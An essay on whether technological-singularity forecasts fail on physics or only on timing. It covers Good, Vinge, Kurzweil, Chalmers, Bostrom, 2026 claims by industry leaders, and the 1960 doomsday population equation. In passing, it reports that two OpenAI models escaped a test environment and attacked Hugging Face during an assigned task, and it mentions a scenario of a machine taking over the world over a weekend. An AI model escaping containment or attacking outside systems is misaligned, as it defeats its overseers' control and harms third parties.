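# Are forecasts of a technological singularity physically implausible or mainly mistimed?

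## What the forecasts claim and the two ways to reject them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, driven by intelligence greater than human, changes the world faster than people can follow or predict. Most forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, and several have named a year. Some also expect machines that build things molecule by molecule, minds that run on computers, and an end to ageing. One group of critics holds that a law of physics or a mathematical theorem rules out the singularity at any date. The other accepts that it could happen but thinks it is much harder to achieve, and so will come much later, than the forecasters expect.

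The term comes from Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Mathematicians use the word for a point where a quantity outgrows every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. Ulam gave no date or mechanism for the singularity, and he did not make clear whose remark it was, though later writers attributed it to von Neumann. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the idea back further to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction and later extended the law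 to human thought.

### Three meanings of the word

I. J. Good, a British statistician, supplied a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean this feedback loop.

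"Unquestionably" is too strong, because a machine that designs better than people do may still find each further improvement harder than the last. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the missing condition: in a real explosion, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a critical mass of uranium. If k is that average, one improvement leads to 1 + k + k² + … improvements in all. With k = 0.9, the sum is 10 and the process dies out, while with k above 1 it grows until it meets some limit. So anyone who rejects the intelligence explosion has to argue that k is below 1, or soon will be, and specify which feedback loop k describes. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves only AI software, AI that also improves chip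 technology, and AI that improves both of these and chip production. Software has the shortest delays and new factories the longest. A software loop too weak to explode by itself might still do so once AI is also improving chips.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more interested in what people cannot foresee. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that past that point "our models must be discarded", and that science-fiction authors, who extrapolate for a living, already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also expected a runaway, but his claim about the limits of prediction is separate and could hold even if the new minds improved one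 another slowly.

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the wall. He argued that the theory of computation suggests future minds would not be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, though some are slower. People could then follow the history of a superhuman age, but only "in extreme slow motion". Vinge had already called a human-equivalent mind running at high speed "weakly" superhuman, and doubted that a thousand years of fast dog thought would add up to any human insight. Aaronson's argument requires that people are already above the threshold and dogs are below it. Even then, the wall remains in practice, because a person who needs a million years to work through a machine's plan cannot predict it in time to act. Their disagreement does not affect Good's loop,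 which does not depend on whether anyone understands the machines.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects much more regular progress. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers. This figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Each technique eventually reached its limits and another replaced it; integrated circuits were the fifth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extended the pattern to technology in general and claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He repeated the forecast in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

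If the rate of progress doubles every decade and is set at 1 in 2000, then t years later it is 2^(t/10). The twenty-first century then brings (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800, years of progress at the 2000 rate, which Kurzweil puts at "on the order of" twenty thousand. The twentieth century brings about 14 such years. The ratio between the two is 1,024, which Kurzweil gives as "about one thousand times". The curve never becomes infinite, and Kurzweil writes that growth rates stay finite throughout and that the singularity will look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced brains. He also thinks it possible, though difficult, to see past Vinge's wall.

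In *Appendix L*, an online essay on Kurzweil, the historian Michael Bess extended the shrinking intervals and calculated that after about 27 years, all the technological change of the twentieth century would take place in eight hours, which he found absurd. His figure requires each interval to be half the one before, but the intervals shrink more slowly under Kurzweil's stated rule. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of twenty years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. Bess's stronger objection is that a trend can hold for a while in one field, as it did for microchips, without holding for history at large. That is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's dates, but not to distrust Good, since an intelligence explosion could begin without any smooth curve leading up to it.

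Fisher and Severini mention a count of nine meanings, but forecasters who hold just the loop, the wall and the curve can already contradict themselves. Yudkowsky observed that the mild versions of these three support one another while the strong versions conflict. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. That person has denied both that the future is unpredictable and that superhuman designers would speed anything up.

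### What transhumanist writers add

Transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and brain, and many of them have three further hopes for the singularity.

- A **molecular assembler** is a machine that builds objects, possibly including copies of itself, by placing molecules under programmed control.
- **Mind uploading** means copying a brain in enough detail that a computer can run the person's mind.
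- An **indefinite lifespan** is one on which ageing sets no limit, though accidents still may. Kurzweil writes that people will live as long as they want, and notes that this differs from living forever.

Kurzweil's book combines these hopes in one story, in which nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across, reverse ageing from inside the body and connect the brain's neurons to computers. Superhuman AI might well bring an assembler sooner, but machines can design better machines without assemblers or uploaded brains. A proof that assemblers cannot work would therefore rule out much of Kurzweil's medicine but not an intelligence explosion. A forecast that superhuman AI, assemblers, uploading and indefinite life will all arrive can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

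### Four questions that people run together

Someone who declares that the singularity "cannot happen" may be answering any of these:

1. **Is the forecast logically coherent?** A machine that designs a better machine involves no contradiction. A precise timetable for a future that nobody can predict does.
2. **Do the laws of physics allow it?** They do not allow a perpetual motion machine, however clever its inventor.
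3. **Could known engineering reach it?** A simple fusion reactor was Deutsch's example of a gap here, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011): beyond present technology, though physicists are confident that no law forbids it.
4. **Will it happen by a given date?** This depends on money, effort, luck and politics as well as on everything above.

If a singularity is incoherent or physically impossible, it can't happen on any date. But a singularity that misses its predicted date, or that no engineer yet knows how to produce, may still be physically possible.

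*Constructor Theory* (Deutsch, 2012) illustrates the difference with two explanations of why a certain perpetual motion machine fails. One is that it would violate a conservation law. The other is that a particular axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. Both are true, but an inventor who has heard only the second will try to fix the machine by building a better axle.

Vinge's essay shows how easily questions of timing and physical possibility can be confused. He reported a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the hardware might fall short by ten orders of magnitude. If so, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". Ten orders of magnitude is about 33 doublings, a delay of 33 years at one doubling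 a year or 66 years at one every two years. Vinge's "never" depended on supposing that chip progress would stall because designers could not automate such complex work, which is a guess about engineering rather than a claim about the laws of physics.

### Why "possible" comes without a date

Deutsch has also given the most general answer to what physics allows. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he holds that every physical transformation anyone can describe is either impossible because laws of nature forbid it, or "achievable, given the right knowledge".

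In *Constructor Theory*, he considers a task that no law of nature forbids but that some obstacle still prevents. If the obstacle is a shortage of knowledge or wealth, it is "parochial", and people could in principle remove it. If no knowledge could remove it, its permanence would itself be a law of nature. The laws would then forbid the task, which contradicts the assumption that none does.

Much of this follows from the definitions, because Deutsch counts any permanent obstacle as a law of nature. A sceptic can accept every step and still doubt that anyone will ever find the right knowledge. Deutsch himself says that if nobody ever performs a possible task, this may be an accident.

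Deutsch and Marletto (2025) state in *Constructor theory of time* that a "possible" task may never happen. Specifying a task means giving its starting and ending states, but not how long the change takes. One can add a time limit, and the version of the principle in *The Beginning of Infinity* covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". Sending a message across the galaxy within a year is then impossible, since it would have to outrun light. But such a limit applies only to how long an existing machine takes to perform the task. The principle gives no way to calculate how many years people will spend learning to build the machine.

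The principle says little about timing, as Deutsch's own view of AI shows. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) carried in abridged form, he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with every cognitive ability characteristic of people, must be possible. The known laws of physics imply that a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can emulate any physical object, and a brain is a physical object. He also wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades, and that a single idea might be all that was missing. The principle is compatible with all of this. The summary of a Deutsch talk that Clifford Siskin put together in *Knowledge Creation and AI* uses the word "inevitable", which the principle supports only if one also assumes that people keep looking and survive long enough to succeed.

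### Impossible, or later than promised

Aaronson's 2008 essay is a clear example of a timing objection, which holds that the event is possible but much harder to achieve and further off than forecast. He wrote that the "Rapture of the Nerds", a mocking name for the singularity, was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humans survive long enough. He doubted that it would happen before 2045, or even before 2300, mainly because far easier problems were still unsolved.

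Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist, represents the impossibility objection, the claim that a physical law or a theorem rules the event out. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he began from Gödel's incompleteness theorem: any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, and that their understanding therefore cannot consist in following an algorithm. He proposed that the brain draws on undiscovered physics that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, no digital computer will ever fully match a mathematician's understanding, though a machine that used the same unknown physics could.

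Vinge named the philosopher John Searle alongside Penrose as a critic whose arguments, if correct, might mean that the singularity never comes. Searle fits that description less well than Penrose. He argued that running a program does not by itself make a computer understand anything, but a machine without understanding in his sense could still design better machines than any engineer, which is all that Good's loop requires.

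If an impossibility objection is sound, it settles the question permanently, regardless of technological trends. But it depends entirely on its premises. Deutsch and Penrose disagree about one of them, whether a computer can emulate the physics of the brain, and Deutsch reports that most researchers in the quantum theory of computation share his doubts that the brain relies on exotic physics. A timing objection makes a weaker claim. If someone said in 2008 that superhuman AI was centuries away, later events could prove them wrong without any change in the laws of physics.

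Disputes about timing are therefore disputes about the rate of progress. Kurzweil recalls a Nobel laureate who told a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a hundred years at the current pace, but replied that it would take twenty-five because the pace doubles every decade. (The formula given earlier yields thirty.) Neither man appealed to a law of physics, and only waiting to see when the machines arrived could settle their disagreement.

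How difficult a problem seems is a poor guide to such rates. In a comment under Aaronson's essay, Yudkowsky pointed out that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible a century before they arrived, and still did five years before. He thought Aaronson had mistaken ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was distant. But he did not conclude that AI was close. He thought nobody could judge well whether a fundamental breakthrough was near or far, which counts against Kurzweil's forecasts from curves as much as against Aaronson's estimate of centuries.

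## How to state the thesis with dates and probabilities

Arguments about timing are rarely settled, because few people write down what they expect, by when, and how confidently. In 2010 Chalmers broke Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into premises that a critic can accept or reject separately, and gave each a rough timescale.

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

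1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable for the latter. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods, which he rounds to centuries, with perhaps an extra century. Earlier advocates had promised decades, but he chose longer periods because he wanted a conservative conclusion that was still interesting.

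Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a situational defeater, and a ban on research or a lack of interest would be a motivational one. If a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would only show that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Under Chalmers's narrower definition, he is wrong if the problem turns out to be too hard, but not if governments forbid the work. He admits that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there.

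Chalmers gives two main arguments that AI will exist. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will learn to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments support the possibility of AI much better than they support any date for it. Chalmers concedes that every route to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that the field's pioneers had made many optimistic predictions that failed.

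The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a more intelligent machine. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers expects that simulated brains, run fast or in large numbers, would help researchers find an extendible method.

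The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's loop, and it depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose superintelligence requires a hundred times human intelligence. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation reaches that level. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, all future generations together add only about 21%. Chalmers thinks the gains are more likely to grow than to shrink, because Alan Turing was only modestly more intelligent than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. But Turing was working on a nearly untouched problem, so his success is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvements to a mature design.

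Chalmers restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. This version requires only a capacity that helps build systems with more of that same capacity, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming might be the first and scientific reasoning the second. This version is easier to test because we can measure programming ability, but we have no scale for intelligence that runs from mice to superintelligence. It also shows that the thesis could fail if machines keep getting better at programming but improve little at anything else.

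Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely obstacle. When he discussed a ban on advanced AI with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, because a ban would only make another country more likely to develop it first.

The later premises are easier to refute than the premise that AI will exist. If human-level AI arrives and nothing better follows for fifty years, that will be strong evidence against the second premise. But nobody can show before 2210, at the earliest, that AI has failed to arrive "within centuries" of 2010. Chalmers took a greater risk of being wrong when he gave his own opinion. He wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

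### Bostrom's thesis and a template

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Nick Bostrom (1998) outlined the case for superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century", that is, by 2033, which most of his readers could expect to live to see. He defined superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the most gifted people in nearly everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but the definition excludes them because they are not intellects; the scientific community cannot hold a real-time conversation, for example.

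Bostrom reached the date by combining separate estimates. He put the computing power of the brain at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest computer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², so speeds had to double about six times to reach the lower figure and sixteen times to reach the higher. At one doubling every 12 to 18 months, he expected supercomputers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher between 2015 and 2024. For the software, he relied on neuroscientists to work out the brain's basic principles of learning, which he guessed would take about fifteen years. He expected human-level AI to help build better AI, and superintelligence to follow soon after.

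In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom reported that an IBM machine had passed the lower figure on schedule, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. The hardware part of his forecast included a number that anyone could look up, but he himself called the software part a wild guess.

The original paper also gave no probability. Ten years later, in a 2008 postscript, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. He explained that outlining "the case for" a date did not mean there was no case against it. Anyone who had cited him in the meantime as predicting superintelligence by 2033 had overstated his view.

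Bostrom gave a date and Chalmers spelled out the conditions. A complete dated thesis has five parts:

- the event, described without any term whose meaning is in dispute
- an observable test, which people who disagree about the forecast can accept in advance
- the date by which the test should succeed
- the probability that it will
- the conditions under which the forecast is void, as opposed to wrong.

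Bostrom could then state his thesis as a 40% probability that, by the end of 2033, one AI system will outperform leading specialists in at least nine of ten named fields, including physics, medicine and negotiation. A panel chosen by both sides would set and mark the tasks, and the forecast would be void if a war or an international ban stopped the training of new models. The panel and the 40% are invented for illustration. Details like these let a critic say exactly which part is wrong, and let everyone check in January 2034 whether the forecast came true.

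A forecast that depends on a condition should also give the probability of that condition. If a forecaster gives the event a 60% chance provided nobody bans the research, and sees a 30% chance of a ban that would prevent it, the overall forecast is 0.7 × 60%, or 42%. Quoting only the 60% would make the forecaster sound much more confident than they are.

### When it starts and how fast it runs

Chalmers's "before long" is about when machines reach human level, and his "soon after" is about how fast progress is from there, so a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

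In *When Is “Soon”?*, the economist Robin Hanson recalled a long debate with Yudkowsky. Both thought that machine intelligence was coming and would matter a great deal, but Yudkowsky favoured scenarios such as a single machine in a basement that grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Hanson remarked that Chalmers seemed inspired by such scenarios but wrote only of what would come "within centuries". Someone who finds the weekend scenario absurd may still accept a forecast that allows centuries.

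In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2022) disputes only the speed of improvement. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that they would then improve fast enough to leave people far behind. He points out that even steady exponential growth may be too slow. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Bostrom's later work, by contrast, calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years.

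Speed depends on the generation time, the time from one AI system to its successor. The 49 generations in the earlier example fit into thirty years if each takes about seven months, and into one year only if each takes about a week. Someone who expects all 49 generations within a year therefore has to explain how a machine could design, train and test its successor in about a week.

Changes outside the laboratory may take longer still. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) pointed out that companies would have to redesign their work and governments would have to build expertise before even a rapid explosion inside the labs transformed daily life. A careful forecaster would therefore give separate dates for the first machine that passes the test, superintelligence, and a measurable effect on the world, such as a change in the economy's growth rate.

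### One formula for both objections

For any event and any date t,

P(event by t) = P(it ever happens) × P(by t, given that it happens).

An impossibility objection is a reason to lower P(it ever happens), while a timing objection is a reason to lower only P(by t, given that it happens). Because the formula multiplies the two, critics who disagree about both can arrive at the same number. Suppose one critic thinks there is a 10% chance that superhuman AI will ever exist and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will come by 2045. Another is sure that it will exist and thinks there is a 5% chance of it by 2045. Both put the chance of superhuman AI by 2045 at 5%, but their forecasts for a much later date can differ. For the year 2300, the first critic cannot go above 10%, while the second may well say 60%.

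An event may never happen because physics forbids it, because people destroy themselves first, or because they decide against it and keep to that decision. Deutsch is certain that AGI is possible, but he allows that people may never perform a possible task. A low value for P(it ever happens) therefore doesn't show that someone thinks physics rules out AI, since they may expect a war to prevent it.

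### What a missed date proves

Suppose that at the start of 2006 someone gives a 50% probability to a singularity never happening and spreads the other 50% evenly over the years 2006 to 2105, or half a percentage point a year. After twenty years without a singularity, the ten points assigned to those years drop out, and the remaining ninety are scaled up to a hundred. The probability of "never" is now 50/90, or about 56%.

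So two decades without the event have raised this person's probability of "never" by less than six points. They have also raised the probability of the event in the next twenty years to 11% (ten points out of the remaining ninety), slightly above the 10% given to the first twenty. If the event still had not happened, "never" would stand at 67% by the end of 2055 and would reach 100% only at the end of 2105, because the forecaster assigned no probability to later dates.

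The result depends on how tightly the forecaster bunched the dates. If someone else also gave "never" 50%, but put 45 points on the first twenty years and 5 on everything afterwards, the same silence would raise "never" to 50/55, or 91%. In general, if N is the initial probability of "never" and F is the share of the remaining probability that lay on the years now past, the new probability of "never" is

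N / (1 − (1 − N) × F).

The first forecaster's F was 0.2 and the second's was 0.9. A missed date is strong evidence of impossibility only for people who were sure the event would happen by then if it ever happened, and few critics of the singularity have believed that.

A missed date can greatly damage a forecaster's credibility. Suppose you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives an event a 90% chance of happening by 2025 while the other gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, you should trust the second nine times as much as the first, because the second gave that outcome a 90% chance and the first gave it 10%. You would have learned that the first was overconfident, but almost nothing about whether the event is possible.

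Bostrom made a similar point about AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. He wrote that it showed AI was harder than some pioneers had thought, but went "no way" towards showing that AI would remain unfeasible forever. That is a little too strong, because each year without AI makes "never" slightly more probable. But he had a specific explanation for the stagnation, which was that the computers of the time had about as much power as an insect's brain.

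To get 56%, we also assumed that our forecaster learned nothing in twenty years except that the event had not happened. Anyone who followed AI from 2006 to 2025 would have seen machines learn to write programs and hold conversations, and might well have ended up giving "never" a lower probability than they did at the start.

### The claims of 2026 that it has begun

Elon Musk said on a podcast in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity". According to LaPresse (2026), he described it as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence. The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026) reported that he told the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month that AI smarter than any human might arrive by the end of the year, and "no later than next year". Because the Davos forecast has a date, somebody could mark it right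 or wrong at the end of 2027, given an agreed test for "smarter than any human". The podcast claim has no date or test. It is also hard to reconcile with the forecast, since Musk's own description of the singularity includes AI surpassing human intelligence, which he was still predicting at Davos.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Taken literally, the later statement places the singularity in the future, although the earlier one said it had already begun. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so nobody can say which statement was wrong.

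Whether Altman was right in July that the singularity had arrived depends on how it is defined. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described it as the point where the technology can improve itself. His claim had some support under that definition. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had reported signs in May that AI was contributing to faster AI research. But Axios pointed out in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

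Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. By that standard, Altman was wrong. Days before Altman's remark was published, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jackson did not think this met his standard, because the models were trying to complete a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

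Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, told Google's developer conference in May that "we're at the foothills of the singularity". He later told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he took the word to mean "the era that we're in". Under that definition, the statement could hardly be false. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) helped to host, he predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills. This prediction has a date but no way to judge whether it came true. His claim that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, reported in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), is more useful because it includes an event and a date, though "could" doesn't specify a probability.

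Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came much closer to a dated thesis. In *Import AI 455*, published in May, Clark (2026) put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He meant an AI system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that he gave 30% for 2027. If 2029 begins without such a system, Clark will have given that outcome a probability of at most 40%, while a sceptic who put the chance of such a system at 10% will have given it 90%. The odds favouring the sceptic's view over Clark's should then rise by a factor of at least 2.25, which would make Clark less credible but would not refute him.

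The test is the weak part of Clark's forecast. A system that could build its successor, but whose owners never let it try, would meet the test as he wrote it but not the version in Axios' May report, in which a model fully trains its successor. The word "plausibly" also leaves room for argument about any system that has not tried. His wording includes no conditions either, which may matter because Altman said in December that there would have to be limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go. Chalmers would call such limits a motivational defeater. If governments imposed them in 2027 and no system able to build its successor appeared, Clark's forecast would be wrong, but Chalmers's thesis would not be refuted.

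The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, rejected the announcements and added that nobody knows what the word means. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to his title, because someone who doesn't know what would count as reaching the singularity can't tell whether we have reached it.

### Whether to drop the concept

In 2023 Philosophy & Technology published an argument for abandoning the concept of a technological singularity. According to the argument, talk of a singularity is literal, metaphorical or nonsense, and each option is bad for people who believe in one.

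A literal singularity is a point where some quantity becomes infinite. Such points occur in equations but probably never in nature. For example, a simple formula for water circling a drain gives an infinite speed at the exact centre, which only shows that the formula fails there. If "singularity" is instead a metaphor for ever faster progress, the evidence does not favour it, because the same data fit a curve that accelerates for a while and then levels off. If the word has neither sense, the claim that a singularity will happen soon is meaningless, and no observation could show it to be false. Researchers should therefore stop looking for the right definition and work on real problems.

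Few forecasts of a singularity predict literally infinite growth, so showing that such growth is physically impossible refutes very little. Kurzweil's growth rates stay finite, and Chalmers says that physical limits rule out infinite speed or intelligence. He kept the name "singularity" because he thought machines might still go far beyond human capacity in a relatively short time.

The case against the metaphor is better, but it is a reason to doubt the forecast. If present data fit two curves equally well, it is sensible to give both some probability and wait for data that separate them. Data can separate the curves only if they imply different outcomes, so the forecast must mean something. Like Bess's objection to extended trends, the case against the metaphor also counts more against Kurzweil's curve than against Good's loop.

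It is hard to defend Altman or Hassabis against the charge of nonsense, because their 2026 statements included no test and Hassabis's definition left nothing to test. The charge does not affect Chalmers's premises, which are stated in terms of AI, AI+ and AI++, or the forecasts of Bostrom and Clark, who state what they expect without using the word "singularity". The trilemma's author accepts that machines may reach superhuman intelligence whether or not the concept of a singularity survives. Anyone persuaded by the argument can drop the word and still check Clark's forecast on 1 January 2029 by asking whether an AI system can build its successor without human help.

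## Growth to infinity in a finite time

To become infinite by a particular date, a quantity must double infinitely many times before then, so its doubling time must keep shrinking. Exponential growth, which most people have in mind when they call progress explosive, has a constant doubling time, so it can continue forever without becoming infinite on any date.

### Three kinds of growth

Under exponential growth a quantity rises by the same factor in every period, for instance by doubling each year. Under doubly exponential growth the number of doublings per year itself doubles each year. Under hyperbolic growth the quantity follows a curve such as 10/(5 − t), which goes to infinity as t approaches 5. Here are all three, starting from 2:

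| Year | Exponential | Doubly exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 5 |
| 4 | 32 | 65,536 | 10 |
| 5 | 64 | 4,294,967,296 | infinite |

The hyperbola is the slowest of the three curves for almost the whole five years, so someone who measured it in year three would see little reason for alarm. It overtakes the exponential about two months before the end, and the doubly exponential curve in the last tenth of a second.

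Many models of AI progress use a single equation that economists also use for growth:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes how strongly the speed depends on the current level. If r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is 2, doubling the capability quadruples the speed.

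The doubling times show why r = 1 is the dividing line. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, which is the same time if r is 1, 1.4 times as long if r is ½, and half as long if r is 2. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes five years, the next two take 2.5 and 1.25 years, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to ten years. For any r above 1, the doubling times shrink by a fixed factor, so their sum is always finite. On a graph, the curve rises ever more steeply towards a vertical line, or asymptote, at the date when that total time has passed.

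*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the longest that capability can take to reach infinity. If capability starts at A₀ and grows at least as fast as the equation requires, it reaches infinity within A₀^(1 − r) / (k(r − 1)) years. With A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, that is 10 years if r is 2, 100 years if r is 1.1 and 1,000 years if r is 1.01. If r is 1 or less, capability never reaches infinity. A small error in measuring r can therefore move the predicted date by centuries or change whether there is one at all.

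### The doomsday equation

The best-known forecast of this kind was about people. In November 1960 the journal *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species crowding slows growth, but the three suggested that people can communicate and so cooperate against nature, which would make a larger population grow faster per head. Their best fit was

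N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. It typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, this is the growth equation above with an exponent of about 2.

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. The choice of the 13th, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper gave a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so its forecast covered May 2021 to May 2032. It also jokingly extended the curve back to a population of one, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

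The equation matched world population well for three decades. It gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were roughly 3 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates its failure to about 1993, though Willms found that the population was still above the equation's prediction in 1994. After that, the actual population quickly fell further behind the prediction. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the equation requires the population to double in about half the time remaining before November 2026. Shendruk calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that, to keep up, the population would have needed a doubling time of five years in 2016 and of only six months in late 2025.

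For the middle of 2023, the equation gives 54 billion people, but the World Bank counted 8.06 billion. Even if we move the singularity to May 2032, the late end of the margin of error, and keep the rest of the equation, it gives about 21 billion for mid-2023. Doomsday passed with a population of about 8.3 billion, the figure in DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

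The growth rate showed that the equation was failing before the total population did. The equation requires population to grow by 1.7% in 1968 and by 14% in 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had halved by 2020. The total still seemed to fit the equation for about 25 years after the peak because the population had started that period above the curve.

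### Why the curve bent

The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now, according to James's *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children* (2026). The UN expects that around 2050 the figure will fall below the level that keeps a population constant, but according to an analysis described in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), it probably already has. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families.

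Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, long before people would have run out of space. If the population had kept following the equation, it would have reached one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the singularity. Food might have run out much sooner, but it had not run out by the 1960s. In Chalmers's terms, a motivational defeater stopped the explosion, because people could have had more children but didn't want them.

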